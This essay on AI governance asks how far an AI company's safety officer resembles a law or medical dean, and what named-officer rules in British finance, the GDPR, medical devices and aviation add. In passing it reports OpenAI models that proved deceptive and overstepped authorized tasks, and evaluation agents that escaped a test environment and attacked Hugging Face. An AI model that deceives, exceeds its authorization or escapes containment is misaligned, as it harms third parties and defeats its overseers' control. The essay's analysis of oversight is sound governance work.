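A safety concern recently delayed an important product at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August 2026 the company slowed the release of its Astra model because the model could carry out cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems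 without a person guiding each step. The framework requires extra safeguards at that level even during development.

The next case was GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Jain said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

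This is good evidence that a safety judgment can stop a release at OpenAI. The company gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, citing its own tests rather than a regulator's order. The decision is also easier to explain than the August one, because a slower release can mean many things, while OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra as planned.

It is weaker evidence about Jain's power, because she explained the decision in public but may not have made it. If OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership accepted it. The board committee could have stepped in, but there is no public sign that it did. TNW similarly noted that OpenAI hadn't said who decided on the August slowdown.

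The case also may not have tested a conflict between safety and business. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or does things they never authorized, so a commercial executive might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too. A harder test would be a model that customers love and only the safety staff want to stop. If leaders shelved that model despite wanting to release it, outsiders could be much more confident that someone at the company had real authority over safety.

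### OpenAI's review process now

In August, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work and said it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman said at the time that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

The old process focused on the decision to release a model, which comes too late for some dangers. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models that were still under evaluation broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An officer who could only delay a release would have had no power over that incident.

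In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a detailed, evidence-backed argument about how risky an activity is, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries would be hard.

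OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the company's current three-stage process. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in a closed environment, and frontier training runs have no live internet access. The model must pass a review before staff can use it, and OpenAI then tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Another review comes before release, when the main concerns are misuse by customers and large-scale misbehavior. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

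These reviews give a responsible safety officer more and earlier chances to intervene. How much this helps depends on who can fail a model at each review, who can order a halt, and whether a more senior executive can reverse the decision. OpenAI has also begun letting outside assessors work inside the company, which could eventually make it easier to check who holds these powers.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

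The other large American developers have relied on groups more than on a single officer. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal councils approved the company's plan for responding when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. Co-founder Shane Legg leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council, according to the company's April 2025 post *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. Two executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, chaired another, the Responsibility and Safety Council. Legg's council makes recommendations on safety measures, so his role is more like that of a senior adviser than an officer with a veto.

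Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) left release decisions to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The framework didn't name the team's members. Meta declined to sign the EU code in 2025, so it has not promised to separate the four roles.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) provided for "risk owners", each responsible for one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. That is closer to a named officer, but it divides the job, and the framework didn't publish the owners' names. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

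Since January 2026, SB 53 has required companies of this size to publish something about their internal governance, but it doesn't require them to name anyone.

### The safety posts and the rules for deans

The table compares the EU code and the company posts on the features used earlier to compare deans. It adds a row for the power to delay a release, which has no close equivalent in the rules for deans. "Not public" means the company's main published documents on the post don't cover the point. The columns for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely on documents from 2025. California and New York set no rules on any of these features.

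| Feature | EU code: monitoring executive | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI: head of safety | Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council | Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Company decides | Jared Kaplan, as announced in 2024 | Saachi Jain | Led by Shane Legg | Not public |
| Full-time service | No rule, but cannot also run research or products | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
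| Selection | No rule | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Reporting line | No rule | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Access to leaders | Belongs to senior management | Decides with the chief executive; sends reports to the board and trust | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Budget | Appropriate staff, money, information and computing power | Oversees whether resources are sufficient | Not public | Not public | Not public |
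| Tenure or another guaranteed post | No rule | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Qualifications | No rule | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Power to delay a release | No rule | Shares the final decision with the chief executive | Not public; leadership decides and the board can delay | Makes recommendations; councils approve response plans | Leadership team at Meta; not public at xAI |
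| Removal | No rule | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

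## How far does a safety officer's position resemble a dean's?

A safety officer's position resembles a dean's only in part. Both answer for something important while working under a boss who can dismiss them and may have other priorities. But a dean runs the school, while most safety officers check work that other executives direct. The two also differ in what they lose if dismissed, who has a say in choosing them, how quickly their mistakes show, and whether they belong to an established profession.

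### Who is the dean's counterpart?

A dean can act on most of an accreditor's complaints. If too many graduates fail the bar exam, the dean and faculty can admit stronger applicants or change the courses. A safety officer who finds that a model is dangerous usually can't retrain it, and has to persuade or block the people who can.

This suggests that the dean's counterpart at an AI company is the chief executive. Both hire the senior staff, divide up the money and answer for the results. On this reading, a safety officer is more like an associate dean, and the LCME requires little of associate deans beyond enough time for the work. A standards body would then require the chief executive to have relevant experience, enough time for the job and written responsibility for safety. Elon Musk could find a full-time rule hard to meet because he runs Tesla as well as xAI.

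A chief executive who fills the dean's role can't claim that somebody else had the power to act. But chief executives already have the authority that the dean rules are meant to secure, so guaranteeing it would change very little. They lack someone inside the company who can refuse them. The nine law schools that closed or lost accreditation all had deans, and they still admitted too many weak students until the ABA Council stepped in. With the chief executive in that role, the standards body would have to do most of the checking itself, in companies that change much faster than law schools.

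On the other reading, the safety officer is still the dean's counterpart, but the rules have to change. Most law deans report to a provost, and they sometimes have to defend the school against a university that wants its revenue. The LCME's rule on access lets a medical dean take a problem to someone above a vice president. A safety officer faces much the same problems, so the rules on access and resources could apply almost unchanged. The requirement that deans serve full time would become a ban on the safety officer also running research or products, like the one in the EU code. The rules would also need to give the officer the power to delay a model and some protection from dismissal, neither of which the accreditors give a dean.

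The dean's role needs so many changes to fit a safety officer that a bank's chief risk officer may be a better model. Making safety a separate officer's job can make researchers careless, because they may decide that it isn't theirs. Schools have less of this problem because the dean both runs the program and answers for it.

The first reading fits the accreditors' texts better, and the second fits the job that most safety proposals describe. A company could follow both, and Anthropic's policy comes close by having the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The existing posts also combine more duties than the labels suggest, since Anthropic's officer both implements and monitors the policy, and OpenAI's head of safety manages researchers.

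### Does independence or authority matter more?

An officer in a control role needs enough distance from the people running the work to object, and enough standing for the objection to count. These needs can conflict. When OpenAI merged safety into research in 2026, one reason given, as quoted by The Next Web, was a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". That gives safety staff more influence but takes away some of their distance from the people running the work.

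Keeping safety staff in a separate team doesn't guarantee their independence either, because management can dissolve the team. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Banks provide better evidence because many have chief risk officers and their losses are easy to measure. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected, among other things, whether the chief risk officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. From 1995 to 2010, banks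 with higher scores went on to have less exposure to rare but very large losses, known as tail risk. Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

Much of that score measures authority. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) looked more directly at independence in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. They found that during the crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better stock returns and returns on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

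Neither study compared the two, so neither shows which matters more. Both also share the weakness that a bank may choose a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious. Still, they give some support to rules on rank and reporting lines, which the dean rules cover in little detail.

### Tenure against salary and shares

A law dean who loses the deanship normally goes back to being a professor. An AI company's safety officer who loses the post usually leaves the company, losing the salary and any unvested shares, which employees earn only by staying for a set period. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes being fired now especially expensive.

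Academics can keep their jobs through a great deal of conflict. Kentucky's law school offered Ramsi Woodcock a course to teach even after his five lawsuits. An AI company seems unlikely to do the same for an employee.

An officer who holds shares gets richer by approving a launch that raises the company's value, even if they are in no danger of dismissal. A professor's salary doesn't rise when the law school admits more students, though a dean may well feel pressure to fill the seats. Caputo's proposal to fund safety teams with money that doesn't depend on growth addresses a similar problem, and a company could apply the same idea to the officer's pay.

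Wealth can protect a safety officer too. A co-founder in the role who holds a fortune in vested shares can defy the chief executive without worrying about lost income, and may feel freer to do so than a dean on a professor's salary. But the value of those shares depends on the company's success. Like tenure, wealth makes losing the job less painful but doesn't help the officer keep it.

### Who has a voice in the choice?

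Law professors have a say in choosing their dean. Kentucky's provost overrode them anyway, but he had to give the trustees his reasons.

None of the developers' published documents gives employees a similar role in choosing a safety officer. Employees can still apply informal pressure. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff members of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The signers included 394 people at OpenAI. A company that needs scarce researchers has to take such a letter seriously, but signing it doesn't give employees a say in any particular appointment.

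Copying the faculty rule could easily backfire. Professors help choose their dean, who leads them, but a company's researchers would be helping to choose the person who checks their work. They might prefer someone lenient, especially if they own shares. Under a narrower rule, the company could consult only its safety staff, who are good judges of whether a candidate understands the tests. But the head of safety may have hired many of them, and they could be reluctant to criticize a boss who wants to keep the job.

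### Slow results and rare disasters

Law school deans get feedback on their decisions from bar exam results, though it comes years later. The Council's bar passage standard, as revised in 2019, requires at least 75% of a school's graduates who take a bar exam to pass one within two years of graduating. A dean who admits much weaker students this fall will start to see the results in about three years, often while still in office. The pass rate is an imperfect measure because it depends heavily on who enrolls, but it can show that a confident dean was wrong.

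A safety officer may never get such a test. The harms that matter most are rare, so a year without one could mean either that the officer did the job well or that the company was lucky. If the officer delays a model and nothing bad happens, colleagues will see the lost revenue but not the disaster the delay may have prevented.

An officer who can't prove that the delays were worthwhile is easy to dismiss for "poor judgment", which is a reason to protect the officer from removal. But the same lack of proof makes it hard for the board to recognize an officer who really does have poor judgment, so strong protection could keep a bad one in place for years.

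Near misses can fill part of the gap. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examine internal records. Their report described the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. According to NPR, the researchers called their investigation "brief". OpenAI has since been reviewing what its agents did and notifying other affected organizations. A standards body could learn a lot about a safety officer from incidents like this, including whether the officer had warned anyone beforehand.

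### An established profession and a young field

Most law deans are lawyers and most medical deans are doctors, so they usually come from professions with codes of conduct and licenses that a member can lose. These codes address some specific conflicts. For example, the American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. A lawyer who refuses an improper order can cite a rule the employer didn't write.

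A shared professional code makes it easier for an accreditor's reviewers to agree on what good practice looks like. But the code covers how a lawyer treats clients or how a doctor treats patients, and gives little guidance to a dean deciding how many students to admit.

AI safety has no common license or code. A safety officer who refuses an instruction can cite the company's own framework, which the company can rewrite, or a law, but the California and New York laws have little detail on the officer's job. It's also unclear when safety staff may share confidential information with outside experts. Under Sharma's comparison with medicine, AI engineers would develop their own professional standards, but that would take years.

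### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after a dispute over sharing information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

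OpenAI says an investigation found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An internal memo expressed agreement with the three researchers' safety recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. The company has not published the details of what they did.

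The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no specifics and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three write that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

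Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs to enforce its confidentiality rules, and an employer often has good reasons not to discuss former staff publicly. Wang's case also seems quite different from the other two, which makes a single plan to silence safety researchers less likely. But Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and according to the letter, OpenAI wrote its policies for the investigation as it went along. If so, he may have broken a rule that was not clear when he acted.

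OpenAI's policy on raising concerns includes an anonymous hotline and distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret. Safety work with outsiders can involve both. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, though some may also go to a board committee. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in late October to protect whistleblowers.

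### What the firings can show about removal protection

None of the three was a designated safety officer, so the case can't show how OpenAI would treat one. A company might be much more reluctant to fire an executive who is named in its government filings. The case also can't show that protection against removal would have saved these jobs, because if OpenAI's account is true, a rule that allows dismissal for misconduct would have allowed these dismissals.

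The case does show that procedure matters. The researchers wrote to the board's safety committee and two advisory groups after they had already lost their jobs. If OpenAI had been required to give written reasons and let the committee hear both sides before dismissing them, the directors could have judged the dispute while they could still stop the dismissals. That requirement would have been useful even if the directors had approved every dismissal.

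Protecting a single officer would also leave a gap. Korbak said he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. A rule that protected only the head of safety would not have helped him, and might have protected the person who told him he was dismissed. Yet a safety officer depends on researchers like Korbak to learn what is going wrong. Korbak and colleagues write that their firings left former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a stake in this claim, but if they are right, the officer will hear less too.

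California's whistleblower rules may not fill the gap, because they probably don't cover a conversation with a nonprofit evaluator.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI fired someone more senior, a top safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false". This brief secondhand account is not enough to judge the case, but it shows why a rule against firing an officer without good cause would depend so much on who decides what counts as good cause.

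### Resignation as a last resort

A safety officer who loses an important argument can still resign. Two departures in the autumn of 2026 suggest what resigning can achieve, although neither person was a designated safety officer.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, quit Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised legislation to pause AI development. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger made the point without leaving his job, so resignation was not the only way to speak out at Anthropic.

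David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterward. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). If he is right that the main problem is culture, a well-protected safety officer would help less than its proponents might hope.

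Both men got attention, but there is no clear evidence that either departure changed a company's decision about a model. The public record also leaves out threats to resign that worked in private. An officer can resign only once, and then loses access to the test results and meetings that made the warning credible, whereas a tenured law dean who resigns the deanship in protest can still attend the next faculty meeting.

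## What do named-officer laws in other industries add?

Laws in finance, data protection, medical devices and aviation include rules for named officers that accreditors don't have for deans. Depending on the industry, an officer may need a regulator's approval before starting, be protected from dismissal for doing the job, or have authority over the company's money. Unlike the ABA Council's rules for law deans, none of these laws gives colleagues a say in choosing the officer. The evidence that naming an officer changes how a company behaves is encouraging but weak, because most of it is self-reported by companies.

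### Senior managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in 2016 and applied fully to insurers by the end of 2018. It followed a parliamentary commission's finding that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures around the 2008 crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave.

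The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. A firm that wants to appoint a chief executive, chief risk officer or other senior manager first decides whether the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. A regulator must then approve the candidate. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities listing what they answer for, and the firm keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. The firm must also assign certain responsibilities that nobody might otherwise hold, such as making sure its whistleblowing system works.

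Senior managers are personally liable under the "duty of responsibility". A regulator can fine or ban a manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove both. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

The regime doesn't limit dismissal, but separate banking rules require the board's approval before a bank removes its head of risk, which gives that officer some protection from the chief executive. If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, the regime has traditionally let someone without approval fill in for only 12 weeks, while an interim law dean can serve for two years before the university has to follow the full selection procedure.

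### Did naming managers change how they behaved?

In early 2020 the PRA invited 140 banks and insurers of different sizes to take a survey, and 120 replied. One part was for the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm, and the other was for the staff who implemented it. Nearly all respondents thought the regime had meaningfully improved behavior in the industry (94% of the managers and 96% of the implementing staff). A smaller share of managers, 83%, reported a change for the better in themselves and their immediate colleagues.

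These figures are suspiciously high. The firms were answering their own regulator, and the PRA advised "a degree of caution" for that reason. The respondents also ran the regime at their firms, so criticizing it would have reflected badly on their own work. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 PRA-regulated institutions. The sample size is a smaller problem, because 120 well-chosen firms can represent the rest fairly well if they answer candidly.

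The Banking Standards Board, a membership body for banks, asked ordinary employees whether senior leaders at their organization take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The PRA reports that 58% agreed in 2016 and 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were judging their bosses rather than themselves. But the range of employees surveyed widened over those years, and banks were under pressure to improve after the financial crisis anyway.

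The regime's staggered start would allow a stronger test. It has applied to banks since 2016, but to most other financial firms, such as asset managers, only since December 2019. If misconduct fell faster at banks than at asset managers between those dates, the regime would be a likely cause. The PRA looked only at firms it supervises and didn't make this comparison.

The survey is more convincing about small, concrete changes. 94% of firms said handovers between senior staff had improved, and about 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. After important meetings, supervisors increasingly write to a firm to ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. ARI's fictional examiner does much the same when she sends her findings to Unicorn AI's Chief Safety Officer.

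The PRA couldn't confirm, however, that the regime had added anything to the pay cuts executives already faced when something went wrong. Half of the firms thought it had made the industry more risk-averse, and some blamed this partly on uncertainty about what paperwork the regulators wanted. Caution about paperwork may protect managers without making customers safer.

### Few penalties and lighter rules

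Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals. Most cases that led to penalties involved older rules, because investigations take years. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. Bovill, the consultancy that obtained the figures, questioned how effective the regime was when it covered almost 50,000 firms, but about 48,000 of them had come under it only nine months before the count ended.

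Regulators also seem lenient about approvals. The PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020, and by the time of its evaluation it had never formally rejected anyone. However, firms withdrew 98 applications that year, some probably because they expected a refusal, since a skeptical interview can end a candidacy without a formal rejection.

The small number of penalties is hard to interpret, because we would expect few if managers behaved well for fear of punishment, and also if regulators rarely tried to punish anyone.

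In July 2025, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) proposed reducing the regime's burden while keeping high standards. The British government and both regulators aim to cut that burden by 50%, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The regulators published their first changes on April 22, 2026, and most took effect two days later. FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) includes changes to criminal record checks, references from past employers and the 12-week rule. Some firms had asked the PRA to relax the 12-week rule, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026).

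The Treasury also proposed shortening the deadline for regulators to decide on senior manager applications from three months to two. That should make little difference, because the FCA already meets the shorter deadline in 94.7% of cases (FCA, 2026) and the PRA in 98%. Larger cuts depend on legislation.

The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) reports widespread support among firms for streamlining the regime without undermining its benefits. Firms have an interest in less paperwork, so it is mildly reassuring that, after ten years under the rules, so many also wanted to keep the benefits.

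### The data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, puts its named officer in a control role. Public bodies must designate a data protection officer, and so must companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer needs expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but no regulator approves the appointment. The employer only has to give the regulator the officer's contact details.

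Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR make the data protection officer responsible for advising the employer, monitoring its compliance and dealing with the regulator. The employer can't tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, and can't dismiss or penalize the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and can hold a second job in the organization only if the two don't conflict.

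*Guidelines on Data Protection Officers ('DPOs')* (2016), by the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body, interpreted these protections broadly. Withholding a promotion, or threatening to, can count as a penalty. An employer that rejects the officer's advice should record its reasons. The officer has a duty of confidentiality but can still consult the regulator about anything. A similar right to consult an approved outside evaluator might have narrowed the dispute over what OpenAI's safety researchers could tell METR.

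The officer's power is limited in return. An employer can hear the officer's objection and go ahead anyway. Under the guidelines, the employer, not the officer, is responsible if the employer breaks the law.

### When can a company dismiss the officer?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has explained in two German cases how far protection from dismissal can go. One, *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), concerned a woman who became head of legal affairs at a private company in January 2018 and its data protection officer two weeks later. That July, the company gave her notice because it planned to outsource both jobs. Under German law, a company required to have a data protection officer can end the officer's employment only for "just cause", meaning a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The lower courts held that a reorganization wasn't serious enough.

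The company's appeal raised the question of whether Germany could protect officers more than the GDPR does. The GDPR prohibits companies from dismissing officers for doing their job, but this company had apparently dismissed its officer for an unrelated reason. The CJEU ruled that member states can offer stronger protection, as long as it doesn't keep an officer in place who is no longer qualified or isn't doing the job properly.

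A ban on dismissing an officer "for doing the job" is easy to evade. An employer that wants to remove a troublesome officer can announce a reorganization, and the officer then has to show that it was a pretext. Germany's rule requires the employer to justify the dismissal whatever its motive. Germany also protects the officer's employment for a year after the role ends, again unless there is just cause, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a dean's tenure.

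The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) concerned FC, who was the data protection officer for several companies in the same group and also chaired the works council, a body that represents employees. The companies removed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of a state data protection authority. FC sued to keep the post, and the lower courts sided with him.

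The CJEU ruled that national protection can't keep an officer in place if a conflict of interest prevents them from working independently. A conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organization uses personal data, because the officer would then be reviewing their own decisions. National courts must decide each case on its facts. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labor Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2023), found that chairing the works council was incompatible with the role. It did not decide whether an ordinary council member could serve. DLA Piper's *Dismissal of a company data protection officer* explains that works councils handle personal data and sometimes decide what to collect.

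FC's case shows a drawback of strong protection. Even though the regulator wanted him replaced, it took five and a half years to settle whether the companies could dismiss him.

A safety officer with a veto could have trouble passing the conflict test, because an officer who helps decide whether to release a model would be reviewing a decision they helped make. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares that decision with the chief executive, might well fail a strict version of the test. The GDPR avoids the problem by giving its officer no veto.

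### How well the protections work

In 2023, data protection authorities across Europe sent questionnaires to almost 62,000 organizations and officers and received 17,490 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). In the median country, only 46% of officers worked full-time in the role. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said the officer belonged to top management, which makes it likely that some officers were reviewing their own decisions. In four countries, at least 30% said nobody expected the officer to report to top management, although the GDPR requires it.

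Few respondents, from zero to 4.35% depending on the country, said that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalized for doing the job. But 15,108 of the replies came from the organizations, which have little reason to report their own misconduct.

In the survey, answers about compliance were generally more favorable in countries where the authority was formally investigating respondents than in those that ran large anonymous surveys. The countries differed in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if people give more favorable answers to a regulator that knows who they are. The firms that answered the PRA may have done the same.

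The EDPB still found the results encouraging because most officers said that they had clear tasks, received no instructions on how to do them, and that their employers usually followed their advice. The results don't measure whether people's data is safer, but they do show that an officer can have a legal right to independence while working part-time and having a distant relationship with the boss.

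### The medical device maker's compliance person

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745, Article 15* (2017) requires each medical device manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This person needs a relevant degree and a year's experience in the field, or four years' experience without the degree. They must make sure the company properly checks its devices before release, keeps its technical documents current and reports serious incidents.

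No authority approves the appointment, but the manufacturer must register the person's name and contact details, according to *Responsible persons*, a guide from BSI, Britain's national standards body. Several people can share the role if the company writes down who is responsible for what. Very small companies can use an outside expert, who must be available at all times, according to BSI's *Have you identified your person responsible for regulatory compliance?*

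Article 15 addresses independence only briefly, requiring that the person "suffer no disadvantage" within the company for properly carrying out their duties. This covers more than dismissal, but a company that wants to punish the person can argue that they weren't doing the job properly. The article doesn't specify whom the person reports to or set a personal penalty, though member states can set their own penalties.

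In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the proposal would remove the detailed qualifications and make it easier for small and medium-sized companies to meet the availability requirement. If the proposal becomes law, outsiders will have less assurance that the named person knows the subject.

### The accountable manager in aviation

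EU aviation rules require airlines and aircraft maintenance firms to appoint an accountable manager, usually the chief executive. This manager must have the authority to ensure that the company can pay for its operations and carry them out to the required standard. An airline therefore can't give the title to a safety specialist whose budget someone else controls.

The accountable manager doesn't have to be a technical expert. The rules for maintenance firms, for example, require only a basic understanding of the regulations. Much of the expertise comes from a safety manager and from staff who monitor compliance and report their findings to the accountable manager. A maintenance firm needs the aviation authority's approval before it changes the accountable manager.

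The EU's rules on the post don't protect its holder from dismissal or set a personal fine, although national criminal law can apply after an accident. The authority enforces the rules mainly through the certificate the company needs to operate, which puts more pressure on the company than on the individual.

The accountable manager's post is the only one of the four that clearly resembles a dean's. The manager runs the organization and answers for it, while other people do the checking. European airlines have an excellent safety record, but it is hard to say how much the accountable manager contributes to it, because they also have licensed pilots, certified aircraft and mandatory incident reporting.

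### What deans have that these officers lack

The table compares the four posts with the rules for deans.

| Feature | UK senior manager | EU data protection officer | EU device compliance person | EU aviation accountable manager | Law and medical deans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | Required before starting | None; employer notifies regulator | None; employer registers the person | Required at maintenance firms | None |
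| Qualifications | Honesty, competence and financial soundness | Expert knowledge | Degree and experience, or longer experience | Basic understanding of the rules at maintenance firms | Tenure in law; education, training and experience in medicine |
| Independence | No general rule | No instructions, direct reporting to the top, no conflicting duties | No disadvantage for doing the job properly | Runs the organization | Access to the president in medicine |
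| Removal | No general limit, but the board must approve removing a bank's head of risk | Not for doing the job; Germany requires just cause | Not for doing the job properly | No limit | No limit |
| Personal liability | For failing to take reasonable steps | None under the GDPR | None in Article 15 | None in the EU rules on the post | None from the accreditor |
| Colleagues' role in selection | None | None | None | None | Meaningful faculty involvement in law |

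Unlike these officers, law deans have tenure to fall back on and colleagues who help choose them. Approval by British regulators partly substitutes for those colleagues, because someone outside the company examines the candidate. But a regulator mostly sees an application, and the PRA interviewed only about 5% of candidates. Colleagues are more likely to know whether a candidate gives in under pressure. A regulator could ask a few safety staff for their views in confidence before approving a safety officer.

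### Does a named officer become a scapegoat?

Critics worry that naming an officer gives everyone else somebody to blame. After a disaster, the named officer could lose their career while the executives who set the budget and deadline keep theirs.

A British case gives this worry some support. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the outsourcing of the work. He was responsible for the outsourcing, so the choice wasn't arbitrary. But other executives and the board were also involved in the project, and the regulators didn't announce a fine against any of them.

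A penalty can also make it harder for a manager to find another job. British firms must ask a senior candidate's employers from the past six years for references that cover misconduct. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with a bad comment on their record, and it worried that some references might be unnecessarily punitive. A few firms reported difficulty finding chief risk officers, but for 83% of firms the regime had not made senior posts hard to fill.

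Defenders of the regime can reply that a Statement of Responsibilities protects managers as well as exposing them to blame. If something goes wrong in another department, a manager can use the statement to show that it was somebody else's job. Even in their own area, managers only have to take reasonable steps, so a careful manager whose firm fails anyway has a defense. The statement also helps before a crisis, because a manager named in writing as responsible for a risk has a good argument for getting the staff and money to deal with it.

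This reply is persuasive only if the officer's powers match the statement. A safety officer who is formally responsible for "the safety of all models" but can't delay a release will answer for decisions that other people made. The GDPR deals with this by making the company liable, but that gives the officer less personal reason to push hard.

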